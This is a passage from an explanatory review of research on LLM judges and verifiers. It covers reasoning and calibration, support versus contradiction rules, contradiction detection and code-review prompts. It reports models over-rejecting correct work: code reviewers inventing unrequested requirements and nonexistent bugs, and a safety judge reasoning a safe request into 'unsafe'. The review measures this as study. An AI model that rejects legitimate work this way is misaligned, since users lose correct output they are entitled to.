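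A rise in those averages would be expected, because they include only texts that the model ended up flagging wrongly, and the final scores for those texts had to be high. The spread of scores over all the texts is better evidence, and it was also wider with reasoning. Reasoning also removes many false alarms. Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning, but with reasoning it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged only 63 new ones. The false alarms that remained, however, tended to have extreme scores.

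Once a model has written out its reasoning, the text normally commits it to a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judge models, states that "the verdict token transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it." The token's probability then mostly measures how well the verdict fits the preceding text, and it can be as high after a mistaken argument as after a sound one.

Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a verdict for 500 claims from FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia, and 500 from SciFact, which draws on biomedical abstracts. More than 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. They barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 on FEVER and 0.51 on SciFact. Qi and colleagues did not run the model without the analysis, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. The same kind of probability distinguished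 them well on some of their own company's checks of text about jobs and candidates, with areas above 0.9.

### Averaging the two scores, and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to run the model twice, with and without reasoning, and average the two scores. Suppose a faithful answer scores 0.99 for "hallucinated" with reasoning and 0.20 without it, while a hallucinated answer scores 0.99 and 0.80. The averages are about 0.60 and 0.90, which distinguishes the two answers even though their scores with reasoning are identical.

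With averaging, QwQ-32B caught 79.2% on CovidQA at the 1% limit, more than in either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues write that the average consistently matched or beat the better mode in hallucination detection. Their safety results for the five standard models are more mixed. Averaging gave the best result at the 1% limit for three of the five, but Qwen2.5 32B caught 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% without reasoning. Still, averaging kept most of the accuracy that reasoning had added, so it seems a reasonable choice for anyone who can run both modes and has access to the probabilities.

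People without access to token probabilities often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In the safety task, this worked worse than token probabilities at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's stated confidence caught 10.0% of unsafe texts, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities under the same prompt. With reasoning, the figures were 15.5% and 16.8%, so reasoning improved results for stated confidence but worsened them for token probabilities. On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing. Models repeat a few round numbers, so many texts share the same score and no cut-off can separate them.

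Qi and colleagues estimate confidence from the model's written analysis rather than from the verdict's probability. Their method counts how many steps agree with the verdict, checks whether the quotations appear in the source, and measures simpler features such as length and the number of words like "not". A small statistical model, trained on labelled examples, combines these into a confidence score. For separating right verdicts from wrong ones, the score reached an area under the curve of 0.74 on FEVER and 0.91 on SciFact. The count of negative words alone reached 0.72 on FEVER, so much of the gain there may come from a superficial feature.

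Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With reasoning on and the percentage set at 90%, the share of unsafe requests QwQ-32B caught in ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% false-positive limit. K2-Think's share rose from 35.9% to 55.0%. Overall, results were still better without reasoning.

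That instruction discourages flagging, whereas a skeptical instruction encourages it. The main experiments used neither kind of instruction. In the hallucination test, the two prompts for standard models differed only in that one requested reasoning and provided a place for it. Both instructed the model to fail any answer that added information to the passage. The results therefore can't show the effect of a skeptical prompt. They also can't show that reasoning makes a model skeptical, since polarized scores include both confident acceptances and confident rejections.

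### Early beliefs and hidden errors

Chain-of-thought can also make it harder for software to detect errors in a model's answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first tested small models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%. But the probability of the chosen option became a poorer guide to whether it was right, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.80 to 0.76.

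They then tested eight detection methods on longer answers, in 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset, detector and scoring method. Detection got worse with chain-of-thought in 440 of them (57%). Methods that rely on the model's stated certainty got worse by the most. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer but cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Methods that compare repeated answers to the same question were less affected, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, occasionally appeared among the answers.

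Part of this decline may occur because reasoning corrects the easy mistakes and leaves those that are harder for any detector to spot. Cheng and colleagues tested detectors that use the answering model's own signals, which is a different task from giving a verdict on someone else's claim.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons that support what one already believes, may be one source of confident errors. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They defined a model's prior belief as the probabilities it gave to each option when answering directly, and considered the belief strong if one option had most of the probability.

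When Mistral 7B held a strong belief about a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and was more likely to end with the original answer. If that answer was wrong, the reasoning rarely corrected it. Most of these errors arose while the model was writing its reasons, before it chose a final answer.

Reasoning from another model also had less effect when a model's own belief was strong. The researchers gave Mistral reasoning chains written by OLMo 2 that pointed to a different answer from Mistral's. Mistral followed them 83% of the time when its belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%.

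For fact-checking, this suggests that "think step by step" is a poor way to correct a confident false belief, though the evidence is weak because it comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Confirmation bias also can't explain every confident error. The model that judged the safe request was right at first, but its reasoning moved it from 9% to 99% "unsafe".

### Judges shown another model's reasoning

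Some systems show the verifier the answering model's reasoning, in the hope that mistakes will be easier to find. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with ten judges, which saw either an answer alone or the answer with its full reasoning chain. The judges wrote no reasoning and had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection, which is a fairly strict standard.

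The paper lists errors as shares of all answers. The table shows them as separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers, for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each cell gives the judge's result without chain-of-thought, then with it.

| Judge | False acceptances, Qwen3-8B's answers | False rejections, Qwen3-8B's answers | False acceptances, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers | False rejections, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers |
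|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 18% → 94% | 22% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

Qwen3-8B accepted almost any answer that came with reasoning, while the stronger judges became stricter when they saw Qwen3-8B's chains. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, which Tu and colleagues treat as an improvement, but only 23% of the answers were right, so accuracy mostly reflected how many wrong ones it rejected. Claude also began to over-reject, even though the prompt's only skeptical instruction was the request to be sure. The share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%.

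The size of that jump varies. With answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, Claude already rejected 64% of the correct ones without the chains, and 70% with them. With answers from Qwen3-32B, it rejected 71% without the chains and 79% with them.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains misled every judge in the table, much as plausible explanations misled the image judges in Cai and colleagues' test. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning looks convincing even when its answer is wrong. Claude was misled least, but the chains still led it to accept more wrong answers and reject more right ones.

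Chains were more useful in mathematics. On grade-school problems answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o's false rejections fell from 34% to 2% when it was given the chain. However, it also accepted more wrong answers, 16 with the chain compared with 5 without it, though only 22 of the 500 answers were wrong.

Irrelevant statements in the reasoning also changed the judges' verdicts. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains. The answers, 44.8% of which were right, stayed the same. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected at least 97% of the right answers. When the same statements came at the end of the chain, GPT-4o accepted 39.2% of the answers and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.8%.

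## Searching for contradictions and requiring support

Telling a model to reject only what the evidence contradicts is lenient, because the model can then accept any claim the evidence doesn't address. People often ask a model to look for contradictions because they want it to be strict, but requiring the evidence to support every part of a claim is much stricter. In tests, prompts based on these two rules have mostly changed how strict a model is. Searching for contradictions has worked better when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, or when the task was to find conflicts within a set of facts.

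### The two rules

Suppose a verifier checks a claim c, which has parts c₁ to cₙ, against evidence E. Evidence entails a statement if anyone who accepts the evidence has to accept the statement too. Liu and colleagues define the two rules in roughly this way:

Support rule: accept c if, for every part cᵢ, some of the evidence in E entails cᵢ. Otherwise, reject c.

Contradiction rule: reject c if some of the evidence in E entails that c is false. Otherwise, accept c.

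Requiring support relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, while searching for contradictions relies on the open-world assumption. Passengers make the closed-world assumption when they conclude that there is no 9:15 train because the railway timetable doesn't list one.

The two rules lead to different verdicts on the earlier claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is the tallest structure in Paris. The evidence entails the first part but contains nothing about the second, so a verifier rejects the claim under the support rule and accepts it under the contradiction rule.

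When the evidence is consistent, a verifier that accepts a claim under the support rule will also accept it under the contradiction rule. With no evidence, a verifier would reject every factual claim under the support rule and accept every one under the contradiction rule.

How strict the contradiction rule is depends on what happens when the verifier looks for faults and finds none, even though looking for faults sounds skeptical. Similarly, the prosecution in a criminal trial may search very hard for evidence against the defendant, but the court acquits if there isn't enough.

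The right rule depends on the task. Checking that a summary adds nothing to its source requires the support rule, while checking whether a new report conflicts with an old one requires the contradiction rule. Rejecting the Eiffel Tower claim is correct in the first task but a false rejection in the second.

### A true main point with a false detail

Liu and colleagues tested whether models check every part of a claim. They took true and false claims from three scientific datasets: NLI4CT (clinical-trial reports), SCITAB (tables from computing papers) and SciVer (charts from computing papers). The false claims in these datasets usually have an obvious fault, such as a changed number or a reversed trend. The researchers then added about 200 harder false claims per dataset, in which the evidence supports the main point but contradicts a lesser part.

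In one example, a breast cancer trial admitted only Japanese women with HER2-positive tumours larger than 2 cm. The harder false claim gives the disease and tumour size correctly, but adds that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background."

The table shows the results for charts, where the differences were largest.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Harder false claims rejected |
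|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 59.2% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 91.1% | 85.9% |

All eight models rejected fewer of the harder false claims than of the ordinary ones, by 5 to 14 percentage points on the clinical trial dataset, 2 to 15 on tables and 5 to 27 on charts. Larger Qwen3 models did better, but even the 32-billion-parameter version rejected only 73.4% of the harder trial claims, compared with 93.6% of the ordinary ones. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, although the harder claims tend to be longer. When the researchers rewrote ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style, models rejected about as many as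 before.

Liu and colleagues think that the models check only the most prominent part of the claim, the part that a single sentence or table cell addresses most directly, and base the verdict on that. This shortcut works on ordinary test claims because the fault is in the prominent part, so a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model checks every part of the claim.

Models may instead check the lesser parts but get them wrong. The researchers' next experiment, which gave the models extra help in stages, lends this some support. A list of the relevant facts brought no consistent improvement, but adding notes on how the facts relate to each other helped on all three datasets. Adding the conclusions that follow from those notes brought nearly perfect scores on trials and tables, although by then the models had almost been told the answer. So at least part of the difficulty is in combining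 facts, and a prompt to "check every part" can't be expected to fix that.

Some of the harder claims may be unsupported rather than contradicted. In one printed example, the altered conclusion is that models with a component called TVmax are the most accurate "across all attention settings." The table covers three settings. TVmax models score highest in two, and the table has no TVmax result for the third. If the conclusion compares models within each setting, the table neither supports nor contradicts it, and a model using the contradiction rule would be right to accept it. GPT-5 mini wrote the harder claims, and one of the researchers, who could see the intended error, checked them, so a few doubtful ones could easily have got through.

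The models that rejected the most of the harder false chart claims also rejected the most true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 47% of the true chart claims. Its d′, which measures how well it separated true claims from the harder false ones, was about 1.0, the same as Gemini 3.0 Flash's. On trials the figures were 1.8 for Claude and 1.7 for Gemini, and on tables 1.9 and 1.8. Claude was much stricter than Gemini but hardly better at telling the claims apart. Liu and colleagues attribute this strictness to safety training but did not test that explanation. GPT-4o-mini was worse at separating the chart claims, with a d′ of only about 0.4.

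### Five prompts from lenient to strict

Liu and colleagues tested five prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash to see whether better instructions would solve the problem. The table lists them from the most lenient in practice to the strictest.

| Prompt | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Contradiction rule, with parts | Split the claim into parts, and reject it only if the evidence explicitly contradicts one of them |
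| Contradiction rule | Don't reject a claim just because evidence is missing |
| Plain | Decide whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Support rule | Accept the claim only if the evidence explicitly supports every part |
| Support rule, with parts | Split the claim into parts, and accept it only if the evidence fully supports each one |

The results lay along a single ROC curve in this order, with stricter prompts catching more of the harder false claims but also rejecting more true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the same curve, and the support rule moved Gemini towards it. Even under the strictest prompt, Gemini rejected fewer of the harder false claims than of the ordinary ones.

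Compared with the plain prompt, the contradiction rule made Gemini more lenient and the other rule made it stricter. But the contradiction rule also told the model what to do when evidence was missing. A prompt that only says "look for contradictions" doesn't, so the model may still reject claims that the evidence doesn't mention.

Splitting the claim into parts exaggerated the effect of whichever rule it was used with. Under the support rule, each extra part is another possible reason to reject the claim. Under the contradiction rule, splitting may hide an error in how the parts fit together, because each part can look fine by itself.

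This experiment tested only Gemini 3.0 Flash, and five points on a plot can't rule out small differences in discrimination. A smaller experiment had a similar result. GPT-4o-mini solved 198 science questions and 200 competition mathematics problems, then checked its own solutions under a plain prompt and under each rule. Liu and colleagues count as "false positives" both right solutions that the model rejected and wrong solutions that it rejected for the wrong reason. The figures below are recalculated from their counts, with any rejection of a wrong solution counted as correct.

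| Prompt | Science: false acceptances | Science: false rejections | Mathematics: false acceptances | Mathematics: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction rule | 47% | 39% | 39% | 19% |
| Plain | 42% | 38% | 32% | 22% |
| Support rule | 32% | 43% | 24% | 30% |

In mathematics, d′ is about 1.2 under all three prompts, so the rules changed only the model's strictness. In science, d′ rises from 0.3 under the contradiction rule to 0.6 under the support rule, which may be a small real gain. But only 69 of the science solutions and 27 of the mathematics solutions were right, so the false rejection rates are imprecise. The model also gave poor reasons for its rejections. Under the plain prompt, it rejected 75 wrong science solutions but identified the actual error in only 19.

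The researchers also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on their harder examples. It learned to reject more claims, but its reasoning did not improve.

### Finding conflicts within a set of facts

An explicit search for contradictions can help a lot when the evidence contradicts itself. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) took 91 short cases about US income tax and made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicted with a fact in the case. In one, a married couple "file jointly in 2017" and, in the next sentence, file separately in the same year.

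Six models received two separate prompts for each case. The solving prompt asked for the tax due and let the model give no answer if it couldn't determine one from the facts. The checking prompt asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, and offered three labels: well-formed, missing a fact, or contradictory. Labelling a well-formed case contradictory is a false rejection, and letting a contradictory one through is a false acceptance.

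| Model | Contradictory cases left unanswered when solving | Contradictory cases flagged when checking | Clean cases flagged as contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

The first four models calculated the right tax, within 10%, on about 90% or more of the clean cases. When solving, they usually ignored the contradiction and returned the same answer as for the clean case. GPT-5 mini calculated $6,621 for the couple above, yet when it checked the same text it named the conflict. (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without reasoning first, were rarely right even on clean cases, so their missing answers are harder to interpret.)

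General suspicion can't explain this, because there were so few false flags. A system that withheld its answer whenever the check found a contradiction would lose at most 5.1 points of accuracy on clean cases. Solving each case three times and looking for disagreement was much less effective. For the four accurate models, it caught 11% to 35% of the contradictions and flagged 3% to 14% of the clean cases.

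The same checking prompt caused over-rejection on its other label. Overall, the six models labelled 80% of the clean cases as missing a fact and only 17.5% as well-formed. Their justifications cited the absence of details such as the taxpayer's age, blindness or itemised deductions. But with the solving prompt, GPT-5 mini answered all 91 clean cases.

If the system had followed a strict support rule and stopped at every case not labelled well-formed, it would have rejected 82.5% of the clean cases. Instead, it acted only on the contradiction label and rejected 2.5%. The other label was also of little use for finding real gaps, because models applied it to 80% of clean cases and to 95% to 100% of cases from which the researchers had removed a necessary number.

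Detection depended heavily on the type of contradiction. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts between filing jointly and filing separately, but only 30% to 59% of those between having a child and having no dependents. The second pair isn't strictly contradictory, because a child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests such as age and support, so some of these misses may be correct. Real tax records would also contain subtler conflicts than a sentence inserted to clash with another.

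Models that aren't told to look for contradictions can miss them even in simple logic. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models five-step chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C" and a statement denying a middle step. The expected answer was "Indeterminate". The seven standard models almost never gave it, and the nine reasoning models gave it in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials. Nearly all the models could follow much longer chains that had no contradiction.

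But the prompt didn't say which answer to give if the premises conflicted. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this. They didn't test a prompt that asked the model to look for contradictions, so we can't tell from their results how much one would have helped.

### Listing the errors to look for

A search for contradictions may also miss omissions, because a missing step leaves no statement to contradict. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with explanations of moral judgements about pictures in *Critical or Compliant?*. They planted one of three errors in an otherwise sound explanation: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Human readers noticed 69% of the contradictions but only 39% of the omissions, and wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

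The researchers then compared three prompts for a model judge. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. In the second, they defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. In the third, they also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
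|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The list of error types clearly improved discrimination. The judge caught more than twice the share of omissions with no more false alarms, which a change in strictness alone can't achieve. Its d′ on omissions rose from 0.3 to 1.6. A likely reason is that "error" is vague, and a judge may not count a missing step as an error unless the prompt lists it as one.

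Focusing the prompt on omissions helped the judge catch another 11% of them but raised the false-alarm rate by 30 points. For omissions, this is mostly a change of threshold. If the judge had only become less willing to accept explanations, with d′ still at 1.6, it would have caught about 95% of omissions at a 50% false-alarm rate. It caught 90%, so the extra instruction did not improve discrimination further. The judge also caught fewer contradictions and invented details than it did with the list, whereas a general increase in strictness should have led it to catch more. Park and colleagues suggest that the judge overused the category the prompt singled out.

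The test may favour the prompt that lists error types, because the researchers built the test using a model with the same list to confirm that each planted error was present. This check could have removed errors that such a prompt would miss. People also checked a sample and found the intended error in 96% of cases.

### What counts as a contradiction

People disagree about what counts as a contradiction, so a prompt that doesn't define the term leaves much of that judgment to the model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, used 275 sentence pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label among 100 annotators. On average, 62 annotators chose that label, and no pair got it from all 100. In one pair, the first sentence says that the American football semifinals are set, and the second says that "they" couldn't disclose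 when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators called this a contradiction, but both sentences could be true if the organizers had chosen the dates and couldn't yet announce them. The researchers picked this collection because its labels were contentious, so people probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

Models flag harmless differences when the prompt doesn't define a contradiction. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), a model flagged two sentences from a WhatsApp privacy policy as contradictory. One listed the company's Irish branch as the provider for European users, and the other listed its American branch as the contact for privacy questions. When the prompt included criteria for a genuine contradiction, the share of flags that were correct rose from 17.1% to 25.0% for a Gemini model and from 9.1% to 26.3% for a GPT model.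 Most flags were still false alarms, and the models reported fewer contradictions.

Models also confuse missing information with contradiction. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that compares each new passage with similar ones already in a document collection. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 83% of the pairs in which the evidence refuted the claim and 11% of those in which it supported the claim. But it also flagged 31% of the pairs in which the evidence was inconclusive. So a model told to find contradictions can be much stricter than the contradiction rule.

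Adding conditions to the definition didn't solve this. A second prompt, meant to be stricter, defined a conflict as two passages giving mutually exclusive values for the same attribute of the same thing at the same time. It did about as well as the first prompt on the claims above. On a set of simpler sentence pairs, it flagged 49% of the neutral pairs as conflicts, compared with about 13% for the first prompt. The second prompt also had fewer worked examples, so the added conditions may not be the cause. Raising the required confidence wouldn't have been an easy fix either, since every contradiction the judge reported had a confidence of at least 0.85.

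Asking a model to criticize its own findings can reduce false flags but also make it miss real contradictions. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested this on 891 documents, about half of which contained one inconsistent sentence. With self-criticism, Llama 3.2 90B falsely flagged far fewer documents than with the other methods tested, but caught far fewer of the inconsistent ones. The difference was less clear for GPT-4o, and no method was best overall at deciding whether a document was inconsistent.

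Chain-of-thought has had similarly mixed effects. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, asked four models whether sets of documents contained a contradiction, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Of the sets, 1,167 contained a contradiction and 700 did not. The paper doesn't list false flags, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Each cell gives the result without chain-of-thought, then with it.

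| Model | Contradictory sets caught | Clean sets falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.6% → 56.6% | 5.4% → 4.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.6% → 34.4% | 0.6% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% → 19.8% | 8.2% → 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 21.6% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3 Sonnet caught nearly twice as many contradictions with no more false flags. The two Llama models mostly changed how readily they flagged contradictions, in opposite directions. The larger one flagged very few sets, with or without contradictions, while the smaller one flagged far more of both. Gokul and colleagues report that chain-of-thought made the larger Llama model worse, and its accuracy did fall from 67.9% to 49.7%. But because it raised almost no false flags with chain-of-thought, it could have been more accurate that way than without it in a collection where most sets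 had no contradictions.

All four models are now old, and some of the contradictions are doubtful. Claude 3 Sonnet generated them, including a type in which two documents conflict only when read with a third. Human annotators, who saw only sets that were supposed to contain a contradiction, found a contradiction in only 17 of 40 sets of this type. One printed example gives the same description of a painter twice and then says that he devotes all his time to his work, which isn't a contradiction.

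## Asking for faults and fixes: why correct work gets rejected

Models reject correct work more often when a prompt asks them to explain and repair faults. The clearest measurements come from code review, where Jin and Chen kept the task the same and changed only the output they asked for. GPT-4o's false rejections nearly tripled when they asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Newer models show a much smaller effect, and faulty labels probably inflated Jin and Chen's figures.

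### The same code under three prompts

Jin and Chen used three public collections of short Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, MBPP has 533 more basic ones, and QuixBugs has 40 classic algorithms. Each entry has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one, so the test measures false rejections and false acceptances on the same requirements. The models judged each program by reading it, without running it.

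The first of the three prompts asks only for a verdict. The second also asks for an explanation, whether the verdict is yes or no. The third, which the researchers call the full prompt, asks for the verdict in step 1. Its steps asking for an explanation and for corrected code both begin "If your answer was NO".

The table shows GPT-4o's results on HumanEval. Balanced accuracy and d′ are calculated from the paper's error rates.

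| Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 86% | 2.6 |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 71% | 2.5 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 63% | 2.1 |

(A rate of exactly zero would make d′ infinite, so these values use a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.)

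Asking for an explanation removed all four false acceptances but added 53 false rejections, which is a very bad tradeoff for most users. But d′ barely changed, so GPT-4o seems to have become much stricter rather than worse at telling good code from bad.

Asking for a fix as well added 24 false rejections, and there were no false acceptances left to remove. The fall in d′ from 2.5 to 2.1 suggests that discrimination also got worse, but the test is too small to confirm this. If GPT-4o's true false-acceptance rate fell from 0.3% to 0.1% at this step, the most likely count among the 164 buggy programs would be zero both times, and the true d′ would have stayed at about 2.5.

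GPT-4o's false rejection rate also rose on the other two collections, from 35.9% to 87.9% on MBPP and from 35% to 60% on QuixBugs. The other four models showed smaller or different changes. Each cell below gives the HumanEval result for the three prompts in order.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% | 2.6 → 2.6 → 2.7 |
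| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% | 2.0 → 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% | 1.8 → 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% | 0.8 → 0.4 → 0.5 |

Claude started with the same error rates as GPT-4o and moved in the same direction, but only by about 10 points. Its d′ hardly changed, so this looks like just a change of threshold. Gemini made fewer errors of both kinds when the prompt required an explanation, but the difference is only six programs out of 328. Mistral became more lenient with an explanation, rejecting fewer correct programs and accepting more than twice as many buggy ones. It shifted the same way on MBPP.

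So asking for an explanation does not reliably make a model stricter. The full prompt, however, raised false rejections for all five models on all three collections, by between 3.8 and 52 percentage points compared with the verdict-only prompt.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact rates. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-4o rejected 47.6%, 78.0% and 89.0% of the correct HumanEval programs under the three prompts. In the later paper, it rejected 26.2%, 58.5% and 73.2%. The rise is about as large in both, but the starting rate is nearly twice as high in the earlier paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash's starting rate is 40.9% in one paper and 25.6% in the other. The later paper doesn't explain these differences, and it gives two figures for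 GPT-4o under the full prompt, 73.2% and 70.7%. The earlier experiment included no buggy programs, so it could not show whether the models had become stricter or just worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

### A verdict that comes before its reasons

Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, like the chain-of-thought prompt in Serafeimidi's thesis. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning stage, so the request for an explanation could have affected the verdict, but the explanation itself could not. The result therefore doesn't contradict the expectation that written reasoning improves accuracy, though Jin and Chen present it as a surprise for anyone who holds that view.

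A more likely cause is that the full prompt implies a fault. Two of its three steps describe what to do after a "no", and none describes what to do after a "yes". A model trained on human text may well have learned to associate such prompts with faults, since requests to explain and fix a program usually come with a program that needs fixing.

This explanation fits the full prompt better than it fits the second one, which asks for reasons whether the verdict is yes or no, yet GPT-4o's largest jump on HumanEval came with the second prompt. Any request to justify a verdict on code may suggest a critical review, but Mistral became more lenient, which counts against that idea. Neither paper tests a version of the full prompt that asks for as much work after a "yes" as after a "no", which would help show how much the implied fault matters. In the 2025 paper, two alternative prompts that put the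 analysis before the verdict mostly lowered false rejections, which is some indirect evidence that the request causes them rather than the reasoning.

Some of the explanations don't support the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with the verdict before it, without judging the code. Among GPT-4o's own answers, it found 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them the model had rejected a program and then described it as if it were correct. We would expect this if the prompt had pushed the model towards "no" before it had found anything wrong. However, contradictions were a small share of all GPT-4o's answers, and in 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, the model said "yes" and then described faults.

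### The faults that models reported

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main fault cited in the model's explanation. Four kinds of fault account for 87% of them.

| Claimed fault | Share | What the model said |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the requirement doesn't contain |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is off by one or mishandles a limit |
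| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the model has misunderstood |

For example, a requirement might ask for every number below a limit. The program correctly uses "<", but the model rejects it on the grounds that the comparison should be "≤". GPT-4o made such claims especially often. Off-by-one mistakes are common in real code, so a model may report one because the bug is frequent, even when the program under review doesn't contain it.

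The faults that the models listed in working programs were mostly wrong results, and rarely style, speed or rounding. Often the models gave no input on which the program would fail, particularly when the stated fault was a logic error, so the largest category, logic errors, is the least informative. The explanations also came after the verdict, so they may be justifications for a "no" the model had already given.

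All of this assumes that the rejected programs were correct, and some were not.

### A repeat with newer models and checked labels

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and examined the programs first. The MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded would pass. MBPP's 533 entries share 91 correct programs, so one wrong label can count against a model several times. Eight supposedly correct MBPP programs, which together appeared in 46 entries, failed stronger tests. In HumanEval, 17 of the 164 supposedly correct programs failed stronger tests.

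Some of the "buggy" labels were doubtful too. More than half of the distinct buggy programs in MBPP would not run, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompts tell the model to ignore. For 28 of them, correcting the indentation gives a program with no known fault. If a model followed the instruction and accepted one of these, that would have counted as a false acceptance.

After removing the programs with doubtful labels and adding Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, Farrag had 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

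| Model | Verdict | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
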